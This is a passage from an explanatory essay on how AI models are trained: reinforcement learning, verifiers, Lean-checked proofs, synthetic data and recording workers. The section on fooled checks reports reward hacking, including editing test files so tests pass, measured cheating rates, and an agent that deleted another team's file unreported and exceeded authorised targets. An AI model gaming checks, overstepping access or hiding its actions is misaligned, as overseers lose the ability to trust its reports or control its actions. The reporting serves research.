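where s is the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average is 0.25 and s is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training pushes strongly towards the two successes and weakly away from the six failures. Every token in an attempt gets the same push. If a successful attempt wandered off on a useless detour, training reinforces the detour too, and only over many tasks does this tend to cancel out.

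If all eight attempts fail, every score is 0, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0. The model has used up computing time and learned nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. More attempts help only when success is not too unlikely, since the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance for a single attempt. If p is one in 10,000, eight attempts will include a success 0.08% of the time, and a thousand attempts 9.5% of the time. If p is one in a billion, practice on that task is hopeless.

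Developers can get around this by starting with something easier. Suppose a job has three steps and the model gets each one right 5% of the time. It will finish the whole job about once in 8,000 attempts. If practicing each step separately raises its success rate to 60%, the model will finish the job 22% of the time, and practice on the whole job begins to work. Expert demonstrations can have the same effect, because a model that has learned from complete solutions is more likely to produce one. Patel says this is why companies need so many demonstrations.

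### How little a long attempt reveals

Even a task of ideal difficulty yields very little information for the work it takes. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). If the verifier reports only success or failure, the average information in its report, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

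The average information in a pass-or-fail result is highest, at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.81 bits at two successes in eight and to 0.08 bits at one in a hundred, because an expected failure provides almost no information. The average is just as low for a model that succeeds 99% of the time and needs to become even more reliable.

In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides some information. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once a model can predict text fairly well, each new token provides less information, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each hard competition problem, depending on the version. If 10,000 tokens of practice yield one bit, that is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. For software jobs that take a person an hour or two,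 Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens or more, so the ratio would be in the millions.

He cautions that these figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. Knowing whether an attempt worked is also far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Marks for partial success could add a few bits, and a proof checker that reports which line failed gives more information than one that only rejects the proof.

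The bits also matter less when the answer follows from rules that the computer already has. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess after 44 million games, which yielded at most 70 million bits of wins, draws and losses, or about 9 megabytes. Most of the work was calculating what the rules implied. Proofs also follow from known rules, but what customers will pay for does not. For questions of that kind, the low yield is a serious problem, and it gets worse as jobs get longer. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, points out that practice on month-long projects would bring one bit of learning a month. A company can run thousands of such projects at once, but it still has to wait a month for the results.

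### Mathematics, where the check is exact

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It concerns waves that come to a focus. They can become extremely intense, but only briefly, so the focusing is usually much weaker than in the worst case. People had proved the two-dimensional version in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The key to the proof is a differential equation that the model invented for it.

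OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in Lean the next day. Lean is a language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can check the whole argument. Once somebody has written down the statement to prove, the check requires no human judgement. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which mathematicians still have to turn into understanding.

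A Lean check covers only the statement it is given. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. Lean checked the central theorem, that one specific space is a counterexample. The accompanying papers go further and conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.

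Progress has been just as fast on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. Mathematics professors and postdocs each spent weeks on a small research project and turned it into a question whose answer a computer can check.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
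| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The two middle scores on the original version come from two Epoch AI pages, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The other scores come from henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% may be due to the June 2026 corrections, which removed seven faulty problems and repaired twelve. The corrected test has 41 private problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one.

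OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5.4 Pro show no sign of this. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

An answer can also be right for poor reasons. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch has since built a harder test that rules out shortcuts. It consists of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget (Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). Astra solved only two, but the test excludes every problem that people or AI had already solved by August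 2026.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

The public evidence does not establish that these results came from practice with checked proofs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but gives no details. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had been training a stronger internal model since 28 August, but does not say how.

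Reinforcement learning played some part in Astra's training, but outsiders do not know which tasks Astra practised on, whether Lean was used to check its work during training, or how many solutions by human mathematicians it had been trained on beforehand.

Finding the proofs after training also took a great deal of computing. On the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, about 10,000 copies of the internal model worked together. They wrote 130 billion tokens and had a solution about 88 hours after they started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. As a single pass-or-fail exercise in training, the whole effort would have yielded less than one bit of information.

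Most of the results cost far less. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts to between $100 and $1,000. It also reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 within days. An earlier set of ten results cost about $2,000 in tokens in total, and the model itself put all ten into Lean (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

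Whatever produced these proofs, they are examples of expert work that no person had written, and developers can train later models on them. Premise 4 is false for mathematics, because models can now produce new, correct, research-level data in days.

### What people still supply

Few subjects have anything like Lean, so people have to build the checks. A practice environment is software in which a model can act and a program scores the outcome. It might be a copy of an office's email and calendar, with a request to arrange a meeting that suits everyone. For written work, experts supply reference answers and a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and another model usually grades the work. A rubric for medical advice might give two points for asking about allergies and deduct three for a wrong dose.

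AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year within two years, Transformer reports, though they spend tens of billions on computing. Some guess that around 20% of computing goes into generating data, which would mean each company spends billions more internally. Patel expects data suppliers' revenue to reach tens of billions soon.

The number of available experts limits how many practice environments AI companies can buy. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds these environments for several leading AI companies. He told the publication Transformer that a shortage of expertise severely limits his work. One of his projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The project needs people who are very good at such attacks, and the number available to hire is limited. Recording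 experts at their ordinary work isn't an easy substitute, because the recordings are too unstructured for current methods. He warned that companies that rush will "just produce slop".

This is one supplier's account, and the scarcity is probably worst in specialities as small as his. For ordinary office work there are millions of potential teachers. If each observed failure takes one engineer a week to fix, as Reed estimates, a thousand engineers would fix about 50,000 failures in a year, and the environments they built could then train every later model. How much 50,000 fixes would improve a model overall depends on how much each one helps with other tasks.

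In some fields, models can also write the exercises. A model can produce many mathematics problems with solutions and keep only those that pass a check. This works because checking a solution is easier than finding one.

Training data also spreads from one company to another. Patel cites Epoch's finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He takes this as a sign that data drives most progress, since a rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface but cannot copy its training methods. The short gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model's answers reflect whatever made it good. If a company had a better learning algorithm, rivals could gain much of the benefit by training on its model's answers.

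### New ability, or better use of an old one

A model that improves with practice may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at something it could already do. To find out which, researchers give the earlier version of the model many more tries. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, a single try will nearly always fail, but 256 tries will include at least one success 99.4% of the time. If practice then raises the 2% to 80%, the model seems to have gained a new ability, even though it could already solve the problem occasionally.

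In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The practised models did better with one try at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given a few hundred tries. Practice had made common solutions more frequent and lost some of the rare ones.

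Luck may explain part of this. The answers in one popular mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a random program hardly ever passes a set of tests.

A group at NVIDIA (Liu and colleagues, 2025, *ProRL*) got a different result by having a small model practise for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. After more than 2,000 training steps, the model could solve some kinds of problem that the original failed at no matter how many tries it got. The range of problems it could solve grew least where the original was already strong, as in much of mathematics. The two studies are therefore fairly easy to reconcile, since pretraining had already covered ordinary mathematics and a short course of practice mostly improved skills the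 model already had.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows more precisely what kind of new skill checked practice can produce. The team invented rules for changing strings of letters and taught a model each rule separately. The model then practised applying two rules in a row, and only its final answers were checked. Afterwards it could also apply longer chains of rules that it had never practised. Ordinary training on worked examples of the same pairs did not have this effect. The skill of combining rules also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic steps.

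The question has no sharp answer, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense it already contains every proof. What matters is how probable a proof is, and long practice that moves from easy tasks to hard ones can raise that probability from one in 10³⁰ to one in fifty.

Some apparent learning has little to do with the verifier. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random scores instead of real ones. Its accuracy on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with correct scores. Random scores did not help models from other families. The Qwen model apparently already had a useful tendency, such as reasoning in computer code, that almost any training of this kind would strengthen. Many studies use only Qwen models, so they may overstate how much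 models learn from practice.

Evidence is mixed on whether practice in one subject improves others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open models that had extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. The training method made a large difference. When one model was trained on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved its work in other subjects, while imitating written solutions made it forget some of what it knew. In the 2026 experiment with four subjects, logic and puzzles improved mainly with direct practice, which suggests that transfer also depends a lot on which subject is practised and which is tested.

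Ord expects skills learned through reinforcement learning to transfer only to a limited extent. Reinforcement learning has often produced systems that excel at a single task, and DeepMind's programs for Atari games usually got worse at one game when they trained on another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, and people kept discovering abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI had not known about. Ord thinks that as more of the training goes into chosen tasks, such discoveries will become rarer and a high score on a practised benchmark will be weaker evidence of ability at other tasks.

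The leading models of 2026 are a little uneven in the way he would expect. On Epoch's index of capabilities, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, and Claude Fable 5.1 beats it there with 167 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But these gaps are small, and Astra is far better than the models of 2025 in both fields. Since OpenAI presumably trained it on both, we can't tell from the scores how much either kind of practice helped the other.

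### Training on unchecked output

Without a verifier, a model that learns from its own output can get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this effect model collapse.

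When each model trains only on text written by the previous one, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease. If a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, the next model can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model. Each generation loses some rare material and adds new mistakes.

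Real developers, however, keep the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models stop getting worse when each new batch is added to the older data instead of replacing it. In a simplified case with an exact solution, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while adding to it keeps the error below π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value. But Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed for a similar simplified case that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can make it useless to enlarge the training set further.

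Selection matters more than mixing. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained models on generated answers to a numerical problem and on generated news summaries. Unfiltered output made the models worse at both tasks, but a verifier prevented this even when it made some mistakes. A verifier helps because it adds information the model did not have. When a computer multiplies out an answer and rejects it, the rejection adds information about arithmetic, whereas unfiltered output only repeats what the model already learned. A verifier that accepts only correct work can still let rare methods disappear, though, which may be what Yue's team saw.

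### When the check can be fooled

The verifier rewards a model in training for passing its check, even if the model didn't do what the developer wanted. Exploiting this gap is called reward hacking. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard programming task fail, and the eighth edits the test file so that every test passes. The cheat is the only success in the group, so its advantage is +2.65, higher than the +1.73 each honest solution would get if two of eight succeeded. On an impossible task, a sound check would fail every attempt and the model would learn nothing, but a weak check can strongly reinforce cheating.

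In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 finished models cheat. It ran the models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
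|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating on the test includes tampering with the score and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

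These rates describe behaviour after training, in scenarios that presumably offer some temptation, so they do not measure how much bad data entered training. But they show that cheating is common in some current models and that developers can make it rare. OpenAI reports a similar improvement on a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

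Cheating seems to carry over to new situations quite easily. InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of those that then saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Agents were also given a fresh problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These experiments did not change the models' parameters, but if developers later trained on what such teams produced, the cheats would become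 training data.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges both miss some cheating. It proposes planting shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This works for the planted shortcuts, but those that nobody thought of are harder to catch.

Checks can also be wrong without any cheating. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the original FrontierMath problems, yet the 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In training, an error in the answer key would penalize the right answer and reward a wrong one.

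Such mistakes do more harm on harder tasks. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 300 correct acceptances and 14 false ones, so more than 95% of the new data is good. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, the same verifier accepts one correct attempt and about 20 wrong ones, so about 95% of the new data is bad. A verifier that is accurate enough to train a model to do what most professionals can do may therefore be useless for training it to do more.

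## Skills that have left no usable record

Checked practice needs a task the model can already do now and then, and a reliable way to tell when it has succeeded. Reed argues that most work offers neither, because people have written a lot about the work but have not recorded themselves doing it. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI's progress in programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, even with today's talent and computing power. He thinks AI companies are in that position for most other kinds of work.

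### Text about work and text that is the work

GitHub, the site where programmers share code, holds finished programs and usually every change that led to them. Programmers produce text, so a model that predicts that text well is already doing much of their work. A founder's blog post about raising money from investors, by contrast, describes the meetings only as the founder remembers them, and a model trained on thousands of these posts learns to write similar posts.

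Reed's example is the card game Dominion. The web is full of strategy advice for it, and Claude can write persuasively about how to play, but Reed says it isn't great at the game. Its training rewarded advice that looks good, and none of that training depended on winning. Even programming has some of this problem. Reed thinks companies can't yet hire the best coding agents outright as engineers because some of an engineer's job never appears in the code.

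*Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) makes a similar case using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people show through practice but can't fully write down. Text carries some of this knowledge, since anyone who reads an internet forum for long enough gets a feel for its culture. But nobody knows how well tacit skills carry over from one job to another, or even from a town planner's job in Leeds to the same job in Bristol. People spend years specialising, and the essay predicts that AI will have to as well, even if it reasons better than any person. It therefore distinguishes "cognitive AGI", which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person.

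### Why better learning might not help

The usual reply to a shortage of data is that models will learn to use data better. Reed answers with what amounts to a multiplication:

effective data = efficiency × relevant data

If a model becomes 1,000 times as efficient at learning from data, it can learn as much from 500 examples as it once could from 500,000, but the added efficiency doesn't help if there are no relevant examples.

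The argument works only if the number is zero, because a very efficient learner could do a lot with five examples. It also treats relevance as a fixed property of the data, when it depends on the learner. In Dubey's platform game, a lifetime of seeing ladders and keys was highly relevant for a person, but a program that started from nothing could not use such knowledge. In the Forethought essay, Davidson suspects that models' poor sample efficiency and poor generalisation are closely connected, since both make them weak wherever data are scarce. If he is right, a better learning algorithm would raise both numbers in the multiplication.

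Some of Reed's examples also leave more of a record than he implies. Raising money produces pitch documents, emails and contracts, which companies keep private. Becoming president of the United States comes much closer to having no data. There had been only 60 presidential elections by 2024, and recording them in more detail would not increase that number. Human politicians learn from the same 60 elections, though they also get practice in smaller races.

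### Why Reed doubts simulation

AI companies could try to generate missing data by simulation. Reed expects this to fail for most work, partly because a system confined to a data centre could not check whether it was really improving. He points to SWE-bench, a programming test, where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. An isolated AI would keep improving at its own tests, and its makers would mistake this for superintelligence.

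An imperfect score can still be useful for training if good work usually scores higher than bad work, though the score becomes less reliable as tasks get harder. How far a model can improve before the score becomes misleading depends on the kind of work, and Reed gives no estimate.

His other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from economics. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a central planner could not run an economy well because the necessary information is scattered among millions of people, an idea Friedrich Hayek later developed. A shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. Prices bring this knowledge together as people buy and sell.

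Reed needs a stronger claim than Hayek's, because scattered knowledge exists in people's heads, and cameras and interviews could collect part of it. Nobody knows how much people will like a product they have not seen. That information does not exist until the product goes on sale and people choose whether to buy it. Reed argues that even a perfect simulator would lack the inputs to predict it, so AI companies will have to put their models to work throughout the economy to find out.

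The argument seems right that some things can't be known in advance, but there are fewer of them than it implies. Past purchases are good predictors of future ones, and a company that sells software can show customers two versions and learn within days which they prefer. Getting that feedback takes much longer for a new car or a new kind of school. Human founders don't know what their customers will want either, so to surpass them, an AI system would only have to guess better or learn faster from its failures.

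Reed compares an AI leaving the data centre to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans for weeks, and within minutes of starting, his plans are irrelevant. Board games are an odd example because they are among the easiest things to simulate. A program could practise the card game Dominion against itself, as AlphaZero did with chess.

Twilight Imperium is harder because players make deals, and self-play doesn't show how people bargain. Meta's Cicero, a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, suggests how much data a program needs to learn this. It combined self-play with the messages from about 40,000 games between people, and in 2022 it ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league. Cicero needed that record of people negotiating, which hobbyists had produced by accident.

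### How models do across occupations

If models needed a record of the work itself, they should do far better at programming than at jobs that leave few records. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, wrote up to two concrete cases of each, and had 41 language models answer them. People with experience of the job graded the answers from 1 to 9, in more than 60,000 evaluations. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

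Overall, 60% of answers were at least acceptable, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The table gives the share of acceptable answers for some of the 22 groups of occupations.

| Kind of work | Acceptable without edits | Average time the task takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Food preparation and serving | 64.8% | 2.4 hours |
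| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Community and social service | 61.5% | 11.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The order is nearly the reverse of what Reed's argument implies. Lawyers and programmers leave more text than almost anyone, yet models did worse at their tasks than at those of mechanics and cooks. Task length explains only part of this. Across the whole study, tasks ten times as long had acceptance rates about 7 percentage points lower. The computing tasks were about four times as long as the repair tasks, which accounts for roughly 4 points of the 13-point gap between them. Lawyers may also grade more strictly than mechanics.

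However, the study leaves out most of what Reed is talking about. It covers only tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For a mechanic, that could include writing up a fault but not fixing the engine. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, but finding out what is wrong is often the hardest part of a job. Mertens and colleagues asked for answers of at most 700 words, and nobody tried the answers out, so a plan for calming an angry customer could get a 9 even if it would make the customer angrier.

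The results show that models can handle the written part of many jobs even when there is little record of people doing those jobs. They don't show whether models can do the rest. Reed would say he expects good written advice from models trained on advice.

The study gives stronger evidence against another of his claims, that developers improve models one patch at a time. Models released in 2025 outperformed older ones by similar amounts in nearly every group of occupations. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' share of acceptable answers rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Either skills carried over between jobs or AI companies bought data for almost all of those jobs, and both possibilities weaken the bottleneck argument. Mertens's team tested no later models, so the leading models of late 2026 presumably score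 higher.

Premise 2, that precise data exist for few skills, therefore seems true but less important than it sounds. A mixture of manuals, advice and related work has been enough for acceptable results on a wide range of written tasks, even without anything like the weather record. There is much less evidence about whether such a mixture is enough for work that depends on seeing, handling or persuading.

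### Recording people at work

If a record is missing, people can make one. Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras on their heads for four months:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years

He rounds this to 300 years of experience, more than anyone could gain in several careers. At about 1,800 working hours a year, it comes to 600,000 hours for each job. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people and 600 million hours. Paying each person an extra $10 an hour to wear the camera would cost $6 billion, a fraction of what AI companies spend on computing.

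Companies have already started on a smaller scale. Memories.ai, a startup that pays people to film themselves at work with a small wearable camera, says it collected more than a million hours in its first month (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). It wants 10 million hours by March 2027. Davidson's plan would need 150 million hours a month, but a business that pays people to wear cameras is easy to expand.

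The footage doesn't contain everything a worker knows. Rick Zhuang of Nvidia, which works with Memories.ai, told Shao that recognising an activity is different from understanding exactly how a hand grips a tool, especially when the camera moves and objects are partly hidden. Customers now also ask for wrist cameras, to record the moment a hand touches something. Zhuang thinks video of people is most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation.

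NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes how Objectways, a company in Karur, India, tries to record some of these skills. Young men there screw bottle lids on and off about 100 times while holding claws like a robot's, so that the recordings match the robot's hand. The company also pays Americans to film their housework, because Indian kitchens often have steel plates and American ones have ceramic, which a robot that learned to grip steel would smash. Small differences like this make it hard to predict how many workplaces a recording project has to cover.

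Four months of recording also can't capture a whole five-year project. It would show 1,000 pieces of such projects at different stages, but never how one person's early decision turned out, and recording more people would not fix this. For skills that belong to a single role, Davidson accepts that an AI system would have to follow the one person who has them, as an apprentice does, which takes longer.

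Davidson's plan assumes a learning algorithm at least as efficient as a person's, which he expects AI systems doing AI research to have found by then. With current methods, AI systems would learn much less from 600,000 hours. Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of robot demonstrations in 2025, and robots still struggle with ordinary housework.

Reed expects the process to be much slower, even with better methods. His example in Transformer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even if all its employees wore cameras, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, he thinks it would take months to gather enough data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and developers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He suspects delays like these would add several years. Neither he nor Davidson bases these numbers on a detailed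 model. Reed's account fits the history of robotics and self-driving cars better, though, and Davidson would have to reply that those fields never had the learning algorithm he has in mind.

Jobs may also change while the recording is under way, a point Reed credits to Herbie Bradley. Once AI handles a company's invoices, the clerk's job becomes catching the AI's mistakes, and the old recordings contain no examples of that.

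### Workers and companies that refuse

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on its US employees' work computers (Roytburg, 2026). It wanted to teach models simple tasks they still did badly, such as choosing from a drop-down menu. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026), employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried about passwords and immigration documents, and some feared they were training their own replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could read the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. It was still suspended in September.

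Meta had the money, the technical staff and complete control of the computers, and it was recording its own people, but the programme lasted only a few months. In Karur, recording has met little resistance on the factory floor, partly because some workers don't know what it is for. A woman who earns $90 a month packing aprons had worn a camera three times before an NPR reporter told her that the footage would train robots. Recording may go fastest where workers have the least power to refuse, which doesn't help much with recording the skills of surgeons or chip engineers.

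Companies may also refuse to share their data, which often contain what makes them better than their rivals. A model trained on the data could end up working for those rivals. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. He expects this to change because the data will become worth far more to an AI company than to the firm that owns them. The AI company could then offer the firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares.

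A market of this kind already exists. Data brokers have offered companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million for their emails, documents and internal chats, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). In their sales pitches, the brokers also cite more than $45 billion in spending by AI companies on private data, far above the billions a year that *Transformer* reports for outside data.

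Many of the startups that sell their internal data to AI labs have failed. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes a service called Asset Hub that has handled more than 150 such deals since April. One founder got about $25,000 for his code and expected around $15,000 more for his company's files and chats. Surge AI uses such archives to build practice environments. The head of that work says one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if the conversations are varied and deep enough.

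In the largest known sale of company records, Google agreed in August to pay $10 million for those of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. At a generous 100 tokens a message, these come to 60 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the text that Qwen3 was trained on. Google presumably wants the records because almost no public text shows how an airline runs from day to day.

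These archives are evidence that relevant data exist, but they come from failed companies, which are a questionable source of examples of how to run a company well. Successful companies have the most reason to keep their records private. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much the archives help, because no company has published a test comparing them with other training data.

The law may also restrict such sales. A flight attendants' union objected to the Spirit deal, and a judge approved it in November only after Google agreed to measures meant to anonymise the data (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Lawmakers in Washington state are working on a bill that would ban the sale of even anonymised records.

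Davidson's preferred solution is for an AI company to train a copy of its model on one firm's data and let only that firm use the copy. The firm doesn't sell its data, and it keeps its advantage, which now exists in a model as well as in its employees. He concedes that the firm may not trust the AI company, that staff may resist, and that learning is slower than when many firms combine their data.

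Sharing data could make learning much faster. Suppose a skill takes 100,000 examples to learn, and each of 50 firms produces 10,000 a year. Together they would have enough in about ten weeks, but each firm alone would need ten years. If a learner needed only 1,000 examples, a single firm would have enough in about five weeks, and sharing would matter little. Private deals also leave the skills spread over many separate copies, so the economy might have many expert models but no single system with all their skills.

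Davidson thinks that refusal won't last in competitive industries, because once one firm has automated its work, the others will have to follow. If too many firms hold out, AI companies could enter an industry themselves. Reed suggests they could build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. This would be expensive, and the AI companies could learn only as fast as their factories ran.

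### Experiments that take a fixed time

Some information doesn't exist yet because the events that would produce it haven't happened. *Transformer* gives the example of an AI system that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Even people who expect very fast progress in AI, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, agree that some experiments can't be rushed.

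Some scientists already report that testing is falling behind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). These are the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow simply because they have more ideas worth testing. But the result is consistent with AI helping more with reading and writing than with testing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists' use of ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages.

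A simple formula gives the most that such help can achieve. If AI makes a share a of a project s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − a) + a/s]

Suppose reading, analysis and writing take 40% of a project's time, and laboratory work takes 60%. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI has to make the laboratory work faster or make some of it unnecessary, for instance by choosing experiments better.

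The 60 years for ageing drugs can probably come down a lot too. A trial doesn't have to follow people for their whole lives, because it can start with people who are already old. The number of deaths a trial needs is roughly

deaths = 4 · (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln h)²

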